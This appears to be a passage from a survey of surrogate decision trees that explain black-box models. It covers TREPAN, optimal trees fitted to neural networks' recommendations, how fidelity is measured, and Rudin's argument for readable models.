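The best-known local method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) illustrates it with a photograph that a neural network labeled "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. LIME divides the photograph into 11 segments, makes many copies with random segments hidden, and records the network's output for each copy. It then fits a weighted sum of the segments to these outputs, giving more importance to copies that resemble the original. A large weight means that the segment's presence raised the probability of "Eskimo dog". *LIMEtree* replaces the weighted sum with a small tree, which can also represent segments that matter only in combination.

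The fidelity of a local surrogate applies only near the case it explains. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), for example, measures fidelity on new variations of that case. A bank would need a separate explanation for each of its 10,000 applicants, and none would describe the network as a whole.

A global tree gives a single description of the target model, but *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) warns that it may smooth over regions where the target behaves differently. Leaf fidelity, which *ReasonX* (2026) defines as the estimated probability that the target gives the leaf's prediction, can help find these regions. Suppose one leaf holds 900 of 1,000 applications and agrees with the network on 882 of them, while another holds 100 and agrees on 68. Overall fidelity is 95%, but the explanation given to an applicant in the second leaf fits only 68% of the applications there.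 OCTs used as surrogates are usually global, so the rest of this section covers global trees.

### TREPAN and the use of new inputs

The simplest inputs are the cases that trained the target model, but they run out quickly as the tree grows. With 400 cases and even splits, a node at depth 4 has only 25 cases from which to choose its test. If the labels came from people, the only remedy would be to collect more data, but here a program can generate new inputs and have the target model label them.

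*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) presents TREPAN, an early method for fitting a decision tree to a neural network's decisions. TREPAN grows the tree greedily but uses at least 1,000 cases to choose each split. If fewer training cases reach a node, it generates more that satisfy every test on the path to that node, and the network labels them.

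TREPAN next splits the leaf with the largest product of two numbers, the share of cases that reach the leaf and the share of those cases on which the tree and the network disagree. Suppose 40% of cases reach one leaf, with 10% disagreement, and 10% reach another, with 50% disagreement. The products are 0.04 and 0.05, so TREPAN splits the second leaf first. Its tests can combine conditions, as in "at least two of these three are true", which makes the tree smaller but each test harder to read.

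Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 splits, as many as a full tree of depth 4 has, and compared them on test data with C4.5, a greedy program trained on the true labels:

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
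| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

On all four tasks, the tree that TREPAN fitted to the network's decisions predicted the true labels more accurately than the tree trained on those labels. TREPAN's use of combined tests does not explain the difference, because another greedy program that used such tests and was trained on the true labels was also less accurate than TREPAN.

The promoter results also show that the tree isn't always wrong when it disagrees with the network. The two disagreed on 14.3% of cases, but their accuracies differed by only 3 points. With two classes, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, so the network was right and the tree wrong on about 8.7% of all cases, and the reverse was true on about 5.7%.

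Part of the benefit can come from the target model's predictions alone. In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) trained trees with soft splits to recognize handwritten digits. A tree trained on the true labels reached at most 94.45% accuracy. A tree trained on a mixture of the true labels and a neural network's predicted probabilities reached 96.76%, about halfway to the network's 99.21%. Probabilities carry more information than labels because they can show, for example, that a particular 3 looks rather like an 8.

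Also in 2017, Osbert Bastani, Carolyn Kim and Hamsa Bastani published an extraction method that describes the training data as a mixture of several bell-shaped clusters. It draws new cases directly from the part of the mixture that satisfies a node's tests. An older approach, the born-again trees of Breiman and Nong Shang, draws cases from the whole range and discards those that do not reach the node. At depth 5, with even splits, it discards 31 of every 32 cases.

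Bastani and colleagues' trees had higher fidelity than CART trees on all 12 combinations of task and target they tested. The largest gain in classification was for a random forest on a dataset of 97 prostate-cancer patients, where their tree had an F1 score of 0.900 and the CART tree 0.818. Their trees were also more stable than born-again trees. With 20,000 new cases per split, two trees extracted from the same forest had the same test at 67% of corresponding nodes on average, compared with 25% for the born-again method.

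### When new inputs are unrealistic

TREPAN draws each feature separately, from the range of values that feature has in the training data. This ignores any relation between features. In the 100 tumors from the previous section, 46 had a large perimeter and 45 a large area, and the two measurements disagreed for only nine tumors. If a program draws them independently, the share of generated tumors on which they disagree is

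0.46 × 0.55 + 0.54 × 0.45 ≈ 0.50.

Half of the generated tumors would therefore be of a kind that makes up 9% of the real ones. With more features, some combinations are impossible, such as children who are retired, an example from *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026). The paper is about measuring a feature's importance, but the methods it discusses have the same problem because they also mix values from different cases.

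The target still produces an output for a retired child, but nothing in its training determined what that output should be. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) shows that random forests follow the true pattern poorly at such points, far from the data. A surrogate tree fitted to such points may use some of its few splits on cases that will never occur, leaving fewer for cases that do.

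One remedy is to generate training inputs close to real cases. In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) take a real case, add a little random noise to its numbers, and occasionally switch a category to a neighboring one. Bastani and colleagues' clusters also help, because one cluster can describe small tumors and another large ones, although features are still independent within each cluster. Whatever the training inputs, users need fidelity on cases like those the target will be used on. Craven and Shavlik and Bastani and colleagues both measured fidelity on real test cases.

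### What changes when a model supplies the labels

A deterministic target model always gives the same output for the same input, whereas patients with identical features can have different outcomes. A large enough tree can therefore match the target on every training input if it can use all of the target's features at full precision. Conflicting labels can still arise if binarization or a shorter list of features makes different inputs look identical, or if the target's output is partly random.

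The tree can still overfit, because a small sample of inputs may happen to favor a poor split. But the user can reduce this risk by querying the target more often, and a standard calculation gives an idea of how many queries are enough. Draw n inputs at random from the population of interest. For any one tree chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its fidelity on the sample differs from its fidelity on the population by more than ε to 2e^(−2nε²). With M possible trees, the chance that this happens to any of them is at most M times as large. Setting that to 5% gives

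n = ln(40M)/(2ε²).

With 50 yes-or-no features and two classes, there are at most 50⁷ × 2⁸ trees of depth 3, or about 2 × 10¹⁴. If the model is run on 46,000 random inputs, then with 95% probability every tree's rate of agreement with the model on those inputs is within two percentage points of its rate in the whole population. Few hospitals have that many labeled patients with a given disease, but a program can often run a model 46,000 times in minutes. The calculation assumes that the inputs are drawn from the population of interest, so adding unrealistic ones doesn't help.

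When a tree learns from a few hundred true labels, validation often shows accuracy falling beyond a certain depth, so a depth limit helps prevent overfitting. With enough queries to the other model, a deeper optimal surrogate is nearly always at least as faithful as a shallower one, so choosing the depth by validation would give the greatest depth allowed. The user has to set the limit by deciding how large a tree people can read.

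Lu and Lee (2022), in *Distillation Decision Tree*, therefore consider pruning unnecessary for surrogate trees, assuming that the target itself does not overfit. Zhou and colleagues are more cautious, since a deep surrogate may copy chance patterns in the target's training data. When the target is a random forest, they test whether its predictions within a leaf vary more than such patterns would explain. If not, they treat further splits as potentially misleading. The right approach depends on whether the reader wants to learn about patients, in which case the surrogate should not copy these patterns, or about how the forest makes predictions for patients, which includes the effects of chance patterns.

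Getting the same tree each time can take far more queries than getting a faithful one. Zhou and colleagues imitated one random forest 100 times with greedy trees of five layers. The trees agreed with the forest on about 95% of new cases on average, and raising the limit on generated cases per split from 10,000 to a million hardly changed this. But all 100 trees had the same structure only when the limit was a million. When two tests are almost equally good, a very large sample is needed to tell which is better, although choosing either makes little difference to fidelity.

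They found the same difficulty with a questionnaire for severe depression. A forest trained on 836 patients used the answers to 88 questions. The surrogate tree needed at most five answers and matched the forest's predictions about 90% of the time. Even with up to 500,000 generated cases per split, the most common tree structure appeared in only 86 of 100 runs.

### What optimality adds

Any program that finds optimal trees can produce surrogates if it is given the target model's outputs in place of the true labels. The term R(T) in OCT's objective then becomes the share of training inputs on which the tree and the target disagree, and α still penalizes each split. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that existing exact programs could be reused in this way, and *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (2025) suggests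 that such programs make trees more useful as global surrogates. Bertsimas, Everest and Stoumpou call an OCT fitted to a neural network's recommendations a Mirrored OCT.

The main argument for using an optimal tree as a surrogate is that it makes low fidelity easier to interpret. Suppose a surrogate of depth 3 disagrees with the target model on 10% of the sample. If the tree was built greedily, either no tree of depth 3 can do better or the greedy method missed one that does. If a solver has certified that the tree has the fewest possible disagreements, then every tree of depth 3 with the same kind of tests disagrees with the target on at least 10% of the sample. Reducing the disagreement therefore requires a deeper tree or a different kind of test.

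An exact program can find a tree with much higher fidelity than a greedy program can. For example, a network might follow the exclusive-or rule from the first section and flag a card payment when either the shop or the cardholder's phone is abroad, but not both. If the four combinations are equally common and each payment has 20 other features that the network ignores, a greedy tree of depth 2 will probably have a fidelity not far above 50%. Its user might conclude that the network is too complicated for a small tree, although an exact program would find a tree with three splits that describes it perfectly.

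More queries to the model being explained would not overcome the limits of greedy growth. Bastani and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their extracted tree approaches the one that greedy growth would choose with unlimited data, and that tree may be far from the best of its size. On ordinary targets, though, optimal search may gain as little as the one or two points seen with true labels.

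Certified trees also show how much fidelity a user gives up for a more readable tree. Suppose the lowest possible disagreement is 22% at depth 1, 14% at depth 2, 10% at depth 3 and 4% at depth 4. A user can then decide whether the six points of fidelity gained at depth 4 justify reading up to 16 leaves instead of eight. With greedy trees, some of the disagreement at shallower depths might come from poor splits rather than the depth limit.

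With a positive α, the solver certifies that the tree has the best balance of disagreement and size, so a larger tree within the same depth may have higher fidelity. Setting α to zero finds the highest fidelity at a given depth. As with true labels, the certificate covers only the tests kept in binarization and the sample used, but a large random sample supports a conclusion about the whole population. With the 46,000 inputs calculated above and a certified maximum fidelity of 90%, one can be 95% confident that no tree of that kind has a fidelity above 92% on the whole population.

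An unfinished search can still be informative if the solver reports a lower bound on the disagreement. Suppose the best tree so far disagrees with the target on 10% of the sample, and the solver has proved that no tree within the set limits can disagree on less than 7%. Then at most 3 percentage points of the disagreement are due to the unfinished search, and at least 7 are due to the limits on the tree.

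Local search provides no such bound. If it returns a tree that disagrees with the target model on 10% of cases, the size limit may be the cause, or the search may have missed a better tree within that limit.

When the target is itself an ensemble of trees, a single tree can match it with 100% fidelity on every possible input, including unsampled ones. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Thibaut Vidal and Maximilian Schiffer showed in 2020 how to find the smallest such tree for a forest. But its size depends on the forest, and it may be far too large to read. Fitting an optimal surrogate instead means fixing the size first and accepting any disagreement that remains.

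## Studies that fitted optimal trees to other systems' decisions

Few researchers have trained optimal trees on the outputs of another system, and explaining a classifier was rarely their only aim. Some wanted treatment rules that a doctor could read, while others wanted a fast substitute for a solver or a way to detect damage in a wing. Because of these aims, they seldom measured fidelity, the share of new cases on which a tree agrees with the system it was trained on.

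### Mirrored OCTs for treatments and prices

In *Multimodal Prescriptive Deep Learning* (2025), Bertsimas, Everest and Stoumpou trained neural networks to recommend medical treatments or prices, then fitted OCTs to the recommendations. Medical records show only how patients did under the treatment they received, so the researchers first estimated how each patient would have done under every treatment.

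For most datasets they used a predictive model with a correction. For the treatment that the patient received, the estimate is

predicted risk + (actual outcome − predicted risk)/(probability of receiving that treatment).

For each treatment the patient did not receive, the estimate is the predicted risk. Suppose the model predicts a 20% risk of death with surgery, and the patient had a 50% chance of receiving surgery. If the patient had surgery and died, the estimate is 0.2 + (1 − 0.2)/0.5 = 1.8. If the patient had surgery and survived, it is −0.2. Neither number is a possible risk for one patient, but over many patients the corrections can offset errors in the model.

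The network then learns to choose treatments with a low average estimated risk. The researchers trained the Mirrored OCT on the same patients and features, using the network's recommendations as labels. They split each dataset into equal training and testing halves five times and trained five networks on each split, for a total of 25 networks per dataset.

The two smallest datasets include clinical notes, so the researchers trained networks both with and without them:

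| Dataset | Cases | Choice | Agreement on training data | Network's improvement | Tree's improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries | 97,295 | Price of strawberries | 98.0% | 110.9% | 110.2% |
| Severe bleeding | 9,998 | Balloon in the aorta or none | 96.9% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| Spleen injury | 35,954 | Three treatments | 92.0% | 20.5% | 15.7% |
| Diabetes | 58,200 | Combination of drugs | 91.5% | 4.0% | 3.9% |
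| Liver injury, no notes | 722 | Surgery or none | 87.7% | 25.3% | 37.5% |
| Liver injury, with notes | 722 | Surgery or none | 84.1% | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Heart valve, no notes | 2,127 | Two types of valve | 79.0% | 20.5% | 21.3% |
| Heart valve, with notes | 2,127 | Two types of valve | 75.7% | 32.2% | 34.5% |

The last two columns compare the recommendations with what doctors or shops did, using estimated outcomes for the test half. The improvement is a rise in revenue for groceries, a fall in blood sugar for diabetes, a fall in the risk of needing a pacemaker for heart valves, and a fall in the risk of death for the other medical datasets.

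### How closely the trees match the networks

Most of the agreement figures look high, but they come from the cases used to fit the trees, so they do not measure fidelity. Bertsimas and colleagues do not report agreement on the test half. They also do not report how often each network gave its most common recommendation, and without that baseline it is hard to tell how much the trees learned.

Overfitting is a particular concern for the liver data. The published example trees have a maximum depth of 7, which allows 128 leaves. A full tree fitted to half of the 722 patients would average fewer than three patients per leaf. The researchers do not explain how they chose the size of each tree. They presumably used local search, since exact search is usually too slow at this depth, and they report no certificates of optimality.

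Other figures in the paper allow a partial check of the baseline. Every liver network recommended surgery for some patients and not for others, but the trees fitted to the networks with notes used, on average, only 76% of the two options. This means that 12 of the 25 trees recommended the same treatment for everyone, so they can't be used to learn when their networks recommend surgery. Yet those 12 must have averaged at least 67% agreement with their networks to produce the overall figure of 84.1%, even if the other 13 matched perfectly. Of the 25 trees fitted to the networks without notes, 7 recommended the same treatment for everyone.

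The diabetes networks were also easier to match than the number of options suggests. The paper's percentages imply that there were 13 drug combinations, of which a network recommended about two on average. In the published example tree, what appears to be the root split shows that the network recommended metformin alone for 75.8% of the patients. If the other networks were similar, a tree without splits would have matched them on about 76% of cases, and the Mirrored OCTs, with 91.5% agreement, would have removed roughly two thirds of the remaining disagreement.

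### Why a good outcome does not show a good match

Bertsimas and colleagues conclude that "interpretability comes with little cost to performance". On the four datasets without notes, the trees' improvement was on average only 1.38 percentage points below the networks'. Most of that difference came from spleen injuries, where the tree's estimated benefit was almost a quarter smaller than the network's, even though the two agreed on 92% of the training cases. The disagreements may have involved patients for whom the choice of treatment mattered most.

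For liver injuries the trees did better than the networks, which is good news for anyone who wants to use them. It does not show that they describe the networks well. Take 100 patients, with invented numbers. The network recommends surgery for 20 of them, and the tree recommends no surgery for anyone:

| Patients | Estimated deaths with the network | Estimated deaths with the tree |
|---|---|---|
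| 20 for whom the network recommends surgery | 6 | 4 |
| 80 others | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 14 | 12 |

If doctors' actual choices led to an estimated 20 deaths, the network's improvement is 30% and the tree's is 40%. The tree does better because it leaves out the network's harmful recommendations. A reader who took the tree for a description of the network would conclude that the network never recommends surgery, and would miss its one mistake.

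Something similar may have happened with the real liver data. The trees' recommendations for a given patient varied much less between runs than the networks' did. The researchers' explanation is that the trees probably could not capture the networks' full complexity and ended up with simpler rules. Simpler rules may well work better with a few hundred patients.

Equal outcomes are also weak evidence that the tree makes the same decisions as the network, because the two can choose different treatments that have the same estimated effect on a patient. The estimates are uncertain too. For heart valves with notes, the network's improvement was 32.2% when the researchers used the notes to estimate outcomes and 8.7% when they didn't.

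An ordinary classifier is easier to check than a system that recommends treatments, because the true label usually becomes known. Researchers can then measure the classifier's accuracy, the tree's accuracy and the agreement between them. A treatment recommendation has no true label, so researchers use estimated benefit instead of accuracy. Estimated benefit can also be mistaken for fidelity, which is the agreement between the tree and the system it explains.

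### What the Mirrored OCTs told their readers

The grocery tree was the easiest to interpret. It used only three prices, $2.00, $2.50 and $5.00, and generally assigned low prices to households with low incomes and high prices to more financially secure ones. A shop could discuss whether it wanted such a policy. The tree agreed with the network 98% of the time and earned nearly the same revenue, so it is probably a fair summary of what this network did, but it still needs to be checked on new households.

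The spleen tree leaves more doubt. It tests features a trauma doctor would expect, such as injury grade, blood pressure and level of consciousness, but it never recommends removing the spleen. At least 11 of the 25 networks recommended each of the three treatments, including removal, for some patients. A doctor cannot tell from the tree alone whether this particular network never recommended removal or the tree missed the cases in which it did.

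When notes were available, the trees could also test 32 numbers from an embedding of each note. Readers cannot interpret these numbers. One published heart-valve tree tests the patient's age, two measures of how well the valve fits, and one of the embedding numbers, while the liver tree tests two embedding numbers. Bertsimas and colleagues acknowledge that these trees only partly explain the networks.

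They also compared Mirrored OCTs with Optimal Policy Trees, which learn directly from the estimated outcomes without a network. The policy trees did slightly better for spleen injuries (16.4% against 15.7%) and severe bleeding (10.8% against 10.2%), but worse for groceries (106.6% against 110.2%) and diabetes (1.7% against 3.9%). Copying a network can therefore be a good way to train a tree, even if the network itself won't be used.

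For severe bleeding, the example policy tree tests only blood pressure and pulse, while the Mirrored OCT also tests consciousness and whether air has leaked around the lung. The researchers suggest that considering more factors may be closer to real practice. But the similar results are not evidence that the extra tests improve treatment. The Mirrored OCT may include them only because the network's recommendations depend on them.

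### Predicting a solver's strategy

Companies often solve the same optimization problem repeatedly with slightly different numbers, such as each day's demand. Bertsimas and Stellato (2020), in *The Voice of Optimization*, trained OCTs to predict the best solution's "strategy" from those numbers, because the full solution can have thousands of variables. The strategy consists of the values of any whole-number variables and a list of the constraints that hold exactly, as when a warehouse ships all it has. Once the strategy is known, the rest of the problem is much easier to solve.

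One example is a shop that plans its orders for 30 periods and pays for ordering, for storage and for running short. If its initial stock is below 7.91 units, the tree's strategy is to order nothing for three periods and then to order exactly what customers demand. The tree depends almost entirely on the initial stock and uses only one of the 30 demand figures. Another example is a tree for choosing which of ten items to pack. The weights and the limits on quantity give 20 numbers that vary, and the tree uses only three of them. In both cases the predictions were correct every time, so the rules are simple and, for the range of inputs tested, apparently complete.

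For larger tests, Bertsimas and Stellato solved 10,000 random versions of each problem. They held out 10% of these to choose each tree's maximum depth (5, 10 or 15) and minimum leaf size (1, 5 or 10 cases). A tree near the upper depth limit could be far too large to read. They tested the trees on 100 new versions, counting a prediction as correct if the resulting solution satisfied the constraints and its objective value was at most 0.1% worse than the best one, with a small tolerance for rounding.

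OCTs met this standard at least 98 times out of 100 on most problems. They did worse when dividing a hybrid vehicle's power between battery and engine over 40 time steps. On that problem, the OCT was right 93 times, the OCT-H 89 times and a neural network every time. The difference between the OCT and the OCT-H could easily be due to chance.

It is easier to score well on this measure than on fidelity, because the program takes the three most likely strategies from the tree, works out the solution for each and keeps the best. Bertsimas and Stellato print the tree for a facility-location problem as an example of interpretability, but the training data for that problem contained only three strategies. Unless a new strategy appears, trying all three gives 100% accuracy however poor the tree's first choice is, so the score is weak evidence that the printed tree is right.

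The aim also differs from that of explaining a classifier. A solver that runs to completion gives an optimal answer, so the tree's training labels contain no mistakes to uncover. The tree describes how the best decision depends on the problem, not the steps the solver took. It can also replace most of the solver's computation. On the vehicle problem with 40 time steps, the method with an OCT was more than 6,800 times as fast as the solver.

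### Diagnosing a damaged wing

In the digital-twin study, Kapteyn and Willcox used optimal trees to estimate damage to the wing of a drone with a 12-foot wingspan. A weakened wing can break in a sharp turn, so the drone should switch to gentler maneuvers when either of two regions of the wing has lost too much stiffness.

The training data came from a simulation in which each region could lose 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of its stiffness, giving 25 combinations. For each combination, the researchers calculated the wing's strain sensor readings and made 100 copies with random noise added to each, for 2,500 cases in all. They trained a separate tree for each region and kept 30% of the cases for testing.

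They set α to zero and the minimum leaf size to one, and controlled tree size by hand through the maximum depth and the number of features per split. The trees for the first region worked well at depth 3 with only two sensors. Their average test error was 0.88 percentage points of stiffness with ordinary splits and 0.4 with splits that combined the two sensors.

The second region is smaller and closer to the wing tip, so damage there has less effect on the readings. With two sensors and ordinary splits, the tree chose the wrong level for 64.4% of test cases, while guessing among five equally common levels would be wrong for 80%. With all the sensors, training error kept falling up to depth 6, but test error was lowest at depth 4. Setting α to zero had removed the penalty that might have prevented this overfitting. Kapteyn and Willcox note that users could choose these settings by cross-validation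 instead.

The trees also gave the engineers practical information about sensor placement. The first tree selected two sensors near the damaged region, although the data did not include their positions. When the researchers fitted the second tree with 67 possible sensor positions instead of the existing 20, it used six of the new positions at depth 3, and the average error fell from 11.64 to 9.89 percentage points.

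Here the tree uses the readings to predict the damage that the researchers put into the simulation. It does not explain another classifier, so the right measure is its accuracy about the simulated wing, not fidelity. Like a target model, though, the simulator can label as many new cases as the user wants.

### An optimal tree built from an ensemble's thresholds

Exact programs that accept only yes-or-no features need a short list of thresholds to convert numeric features, and a poor list can rule out the best tree. In *Supervised Feature Compression based on Counterfactual Analysis*, Piccialli, Romero Morales and Salvatore (2022) took the thresholds from their target model, a boosted ensemble of 100 single-split trees.

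For each training case that the ensemble classified correctly, they looked for the smallest change that would reverse its decision (a counterfactual explanation). On the largest datasets, they left out cases where the ensemble was very confident. Suppose the ensemble rejects a loan applicant with an income of $28,000, and $30,000 is the lowest income at which it would approve the same person. One of its decision boundaries must then lie just below $30,000, so that value becomes a candidate threshold. The measure of a change's size includes a penalty for every feature altered, which favors explanations that involve few features. The user can then keep only the thresholds that occur most often across cases.

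The researchers then trained trees of depth at most 3 on the converted data with GOSDT, an exact program, and with CART. GOSDT also penalized each leaf as much as ten mistakes, a setting the researchers chose after noticing that it worked well. In five-fold cross-validation on six datasets, GOSDT's optimal trees were more accurate than CART's and used fewer features. Keeping only the more frequent thresholds preserved accuracy on most datasets, but not on Magic, where nearly 20% of the training cases became impossible to classify correctly because cases with different labels now looked identical.

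In the talk *Collective LIME*, Romero Morales (2025) called the result a "surrogate optimal tree from a tree ensemble". Her example has two splits and uses feature names from the well-known Boston housing dataset. It predicts the positive class, presumably expensive housing, when at most 11% of residents have low social status and homes have more than six rooms on average. The tree is easy to read, but it is not a surrogate in the sense of the previous section, because Piccialli and colleagues used the true labels and measured accuracy rather than agreement with the ensemble. The tree takes only its thresholds from the ensemble, so it may combine them differently from the ensemble. Using the ensemble's predictions as labels would be a small change and would make the tree a true surrogate.

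### Twelve ways to summarize a random forest

The largest recent comparison of surrogates did measure agreement, but it included no optimal trees. Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, tested 12 methods on 11 simulations and 67 real datasets, of which 39 involved classes and 28 involved numbers. The target was always a random forest of 500 trees. Seven of the methods produce a single tree:

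| Method | How it obtains the tree | Predicts |
|---|---|---|
| CART | Takes the split with the largest immediate gain in purity | Classes or numbers |
| CTree | Chooses a feature by a statistical test, then a threshold | Classes or numbers |
| MOB | Splits where a test shows that one average does not fit all cases | Numbers |
| GUIDE | Chooses features by testing the errors of a linear model | Numbers |
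| SLIM | Takes the split that most improves linear models on each side | Numbers |
| MRT | Picks the forest's most typical tree | Classes or numbers |
| ART | Adds the split that brings the tree closest to the forest's structure | Classes or numbers |

The last column describes the programs used in the study. The first five methods used the forest's predictions as labels. All except MRT build their own trees, one split at a time, and MRT picks a tree that the forest grew in the same way. Of the other five methods, four produce sets of rules and one is a linear model. Where possible, every leaf had to contain at least 10% of the training cases, which limits a tree to ten leaves. The researchers did not tune the methods for each dataset or prune the trees, and acknowledge this may have put CART at a disadvantage.

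No method was best on every measure. On the classification datasets, a rule-based method called inTrees had the best average rank for agreement with the forest on new cases, followed by CTree and CART. SLIM matched the forest most closely on 23 of the 28 regression datasets. ART's trees were the smallest, with two to five splits in the classification simulations, compared with 25 to 76 for MRT. The large MRT trees were the most similar to the forest in how they used features, but they often predicted differently from it. The main results are ranks, so they do not show how far ahead the leading method was.

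Two of the simulations are relevant to optimal trees. In one, the data follow an exclusive-or rule on two of 20 features, with 100 training cases. RuleFit, which combines rules and linear terms, came closest to the forest, followed by inTrees and ART. The CART surrogate was further from the forest than these three. An exact search should have its greatest advantage on this kind of rule, provided that the forest had learned it.

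In the other, which involved recognizing digits with irrelevant features added, the tree that agreed with the forest most often was a CART tree trained on the true labels, rather than any of the trees trained on the forest's predictions. Two models can agree without one imitating the other, because both have learned the same pattern in the data.

### The comparison that is still missing

There seems to be no study that fits optimal and greedy trees of the same size to the same target and compares their fidelity. The studies closest to it each lack something:

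| Study | Optimal trees | Greedy trees | Labels from the target | Agreement on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertsimas and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Not reported |
| Bertsimas and Stellato | Yes | No | Yes | Only the quality of the solution |
| Piccialli and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Not reported |
| Mairhöfer and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* offers limited evidence that a better tree learner can produce a more faithful surrogate. It compares local surrogates, including a hybrid of a tree and a neural network, by R², which is 1 when the surrogate reproduces the target's output perfectly. On a diabetes dataset, the hybrid scored 0.920 and a greedy tree 0.562. But a linear model scored 0.886, which suggests that much of the greedy tree's error probably came from approximating a smooth function with steps. An optimal tree with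 one feature per split has the same limitation.

Mirrored OCTs appear to be the only recent case of optimal trees fitted to neural networks, and no one seems to have published one fitted to a language model's decisions. According to Bertsimas and Stellato, Bertsimas and others showed in 2018 that for several common kinds of neural network, one can construct an OCT-H that is just as accurate on the training data. However, such a tree can be very deep, and each split may combine many features.

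The missing comparison would not be hard to make. A researcher could take the networks from the Mirrored OCT study, fit CART and an exact program to the same recommendations at depths 2 to 4, and count how often each tree agrees with the networks on the test half. A tree with no splits would be the baseline.

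## Whether a surrogate tree explains the model

Measuring fidelity on new cases shows how often a tree matches its target. Someone who reads the tree in order to understand the target relies on a longer argument:

1. The tree gives the same output as the target in nearly every case.
2. A person can understand the tree.
3. So a person who understands the tree understands the target.

High fidelity supports the first premise, and small size and meaningful features support the second. Together they don't establish the conclusion, because two models can give the same outputs while using different features or steps.

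### Same outputs, different features

Take a neural network that approves a loan if the applicant meets at least two of three conditions: a steady job, savings and no missed payments. Half of all applicants meet each condition, independently of the others. The network ignores where people live. But suppose that living in a wealthy district matches the network's decision for 90% of applicants, whichever conditions they meet. The best surrogate trees are then:

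| Maximum depth | What the best tree tests | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | District | 90% |
| 2 | District | 90% |
| 3 | Job, savings and missed payments | 100% |

Each of the three conditions alone matches the network's decision 75% of the time. Using two conditions is no more accurate, because when an applicant meets just one of them, the decision depends on the third. A solver could therefore certify that no tree of depth 2 has higher fidelity than the one that tests only the district. A reader of that tree would wrongly conclude that the network decides by district alone.

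Anyone who can run the network can catch this mistake by changing only the district on each application and running the network again. If no decision changes, the network is not using the district for those applicants.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a dispute over COMPAS, the commercial risk score behind the dataset of the same name, which predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS might use only features correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. Outsiders cannot easily tell because the formula is secret. Rudin would call models fitted this way "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

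Mairhöfer and colleagues' exclusive-or simulation also showed that a surrogate can match a model's predictions without using the features in the same way. RuleFit matched the random forest's predictions most closely but used the features quite differently. The forest's most typical tree was the most similar to the forest in how it used the features, and it tested most of the irrelevant features as well as the two that mattered. A surrogate that tests only those two may therefore be a better guide to the data than to the forest.

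A faithful tree can support a more modest claim. Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, argues that a small tree helps people understand what a model computes, but not the algorithm it uses. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) requires the surrogate to match the target model on every available observation, a stricter standard than usual, but likewise does not claim that the surrogate represents the target's true reasoning. According to *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026), even a correct account of what a reliable model uses does not show that the world works the same way.

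### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin's best-known objection is that if the tree agrees with the target model 90% of the time, its explanation is wrong for one case in ten. A person who cannot tell which cases those are has no reason to trust the explanation of any particular case. If the tree agreed every time, it could be used in place of the original model.

This objection is strongest for people who have only the printed tree. A bank that has both the tree and the model can run them on the same application. If they disagree, the bank knows that the tree does not explain that decision. If they agree, the tree may still be testing a different feature from the model, as in the loan example.

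Rudin also objects that a surrogate adds a second model to check without simplifying the first. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If clerks have a 1% chance of entering each one incorrectly, about 73% of forms contain at least one mistake, and a surrogate doesn't prevent these mistakes.

Her alternative is to use a readable model from the start. One program she helped develop, CORELS, searches for the best short list of rules. On records from Broward County, Florida, it predicted arrest within two years for anyone who met one of three conditions:

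- male and aged 18 to 20
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offenses
- more than three earlier offenses

These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. Rudin proposes that the law could forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

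### Replies to Rudin

Someone whom a network has already rejected wants to know about that network, and a better model later would not help them. A regulator may be able to run the network but lack the power to replace it. Páez adds that European data-protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Rudin answers that it is unclear whether the law requires such an explanation to be accurate.

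Another reply is that the black box may predict better. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth for data with meaningful features, and reports that algorithms differed by at most 1% in her work on New York's power grid. That does not hold everywhere, since the ensemble GRANDE consistently outperformed CART. Whether a readable model is good enough has to be tested for each task, and her weaker proposal would require organizations to do this.

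Some models also take inputs that no small tree can use, such as photographs or long documents. This is a good reason to keep the network, but it doesn't support using a surrogate tree, because a tree fitted to pixels has the same difficulty. A surrogate can help only if someone also supplies readable features, such as a radiologist's description of each scan, and those features contain enough of the information the network uses.

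In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) rejects the demand for perfect fidelity. Scientists often distort things on purpose to make them easier to understand, and nobody dismisses their models for that reason alone. Boyle's law, one of Páez's examples, is useful even though it relates the pressure and volume of a gas in a very simple way. But physicists know roughly when it breaks down, for instance at high pressure. People who use a surrogate tree need similar information about where the tree fails.

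An approximate explanation might also help the people who use it. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the *Hastings Center Report*, argues that approximations can make teams of clinicians and AI systems more accurate and help clinicians justify their decisions. Researchers could test this by comparing clinicians' decisions with and without the tree. If the tree improved those decisions, it would be useful even if it did not describe the model well.

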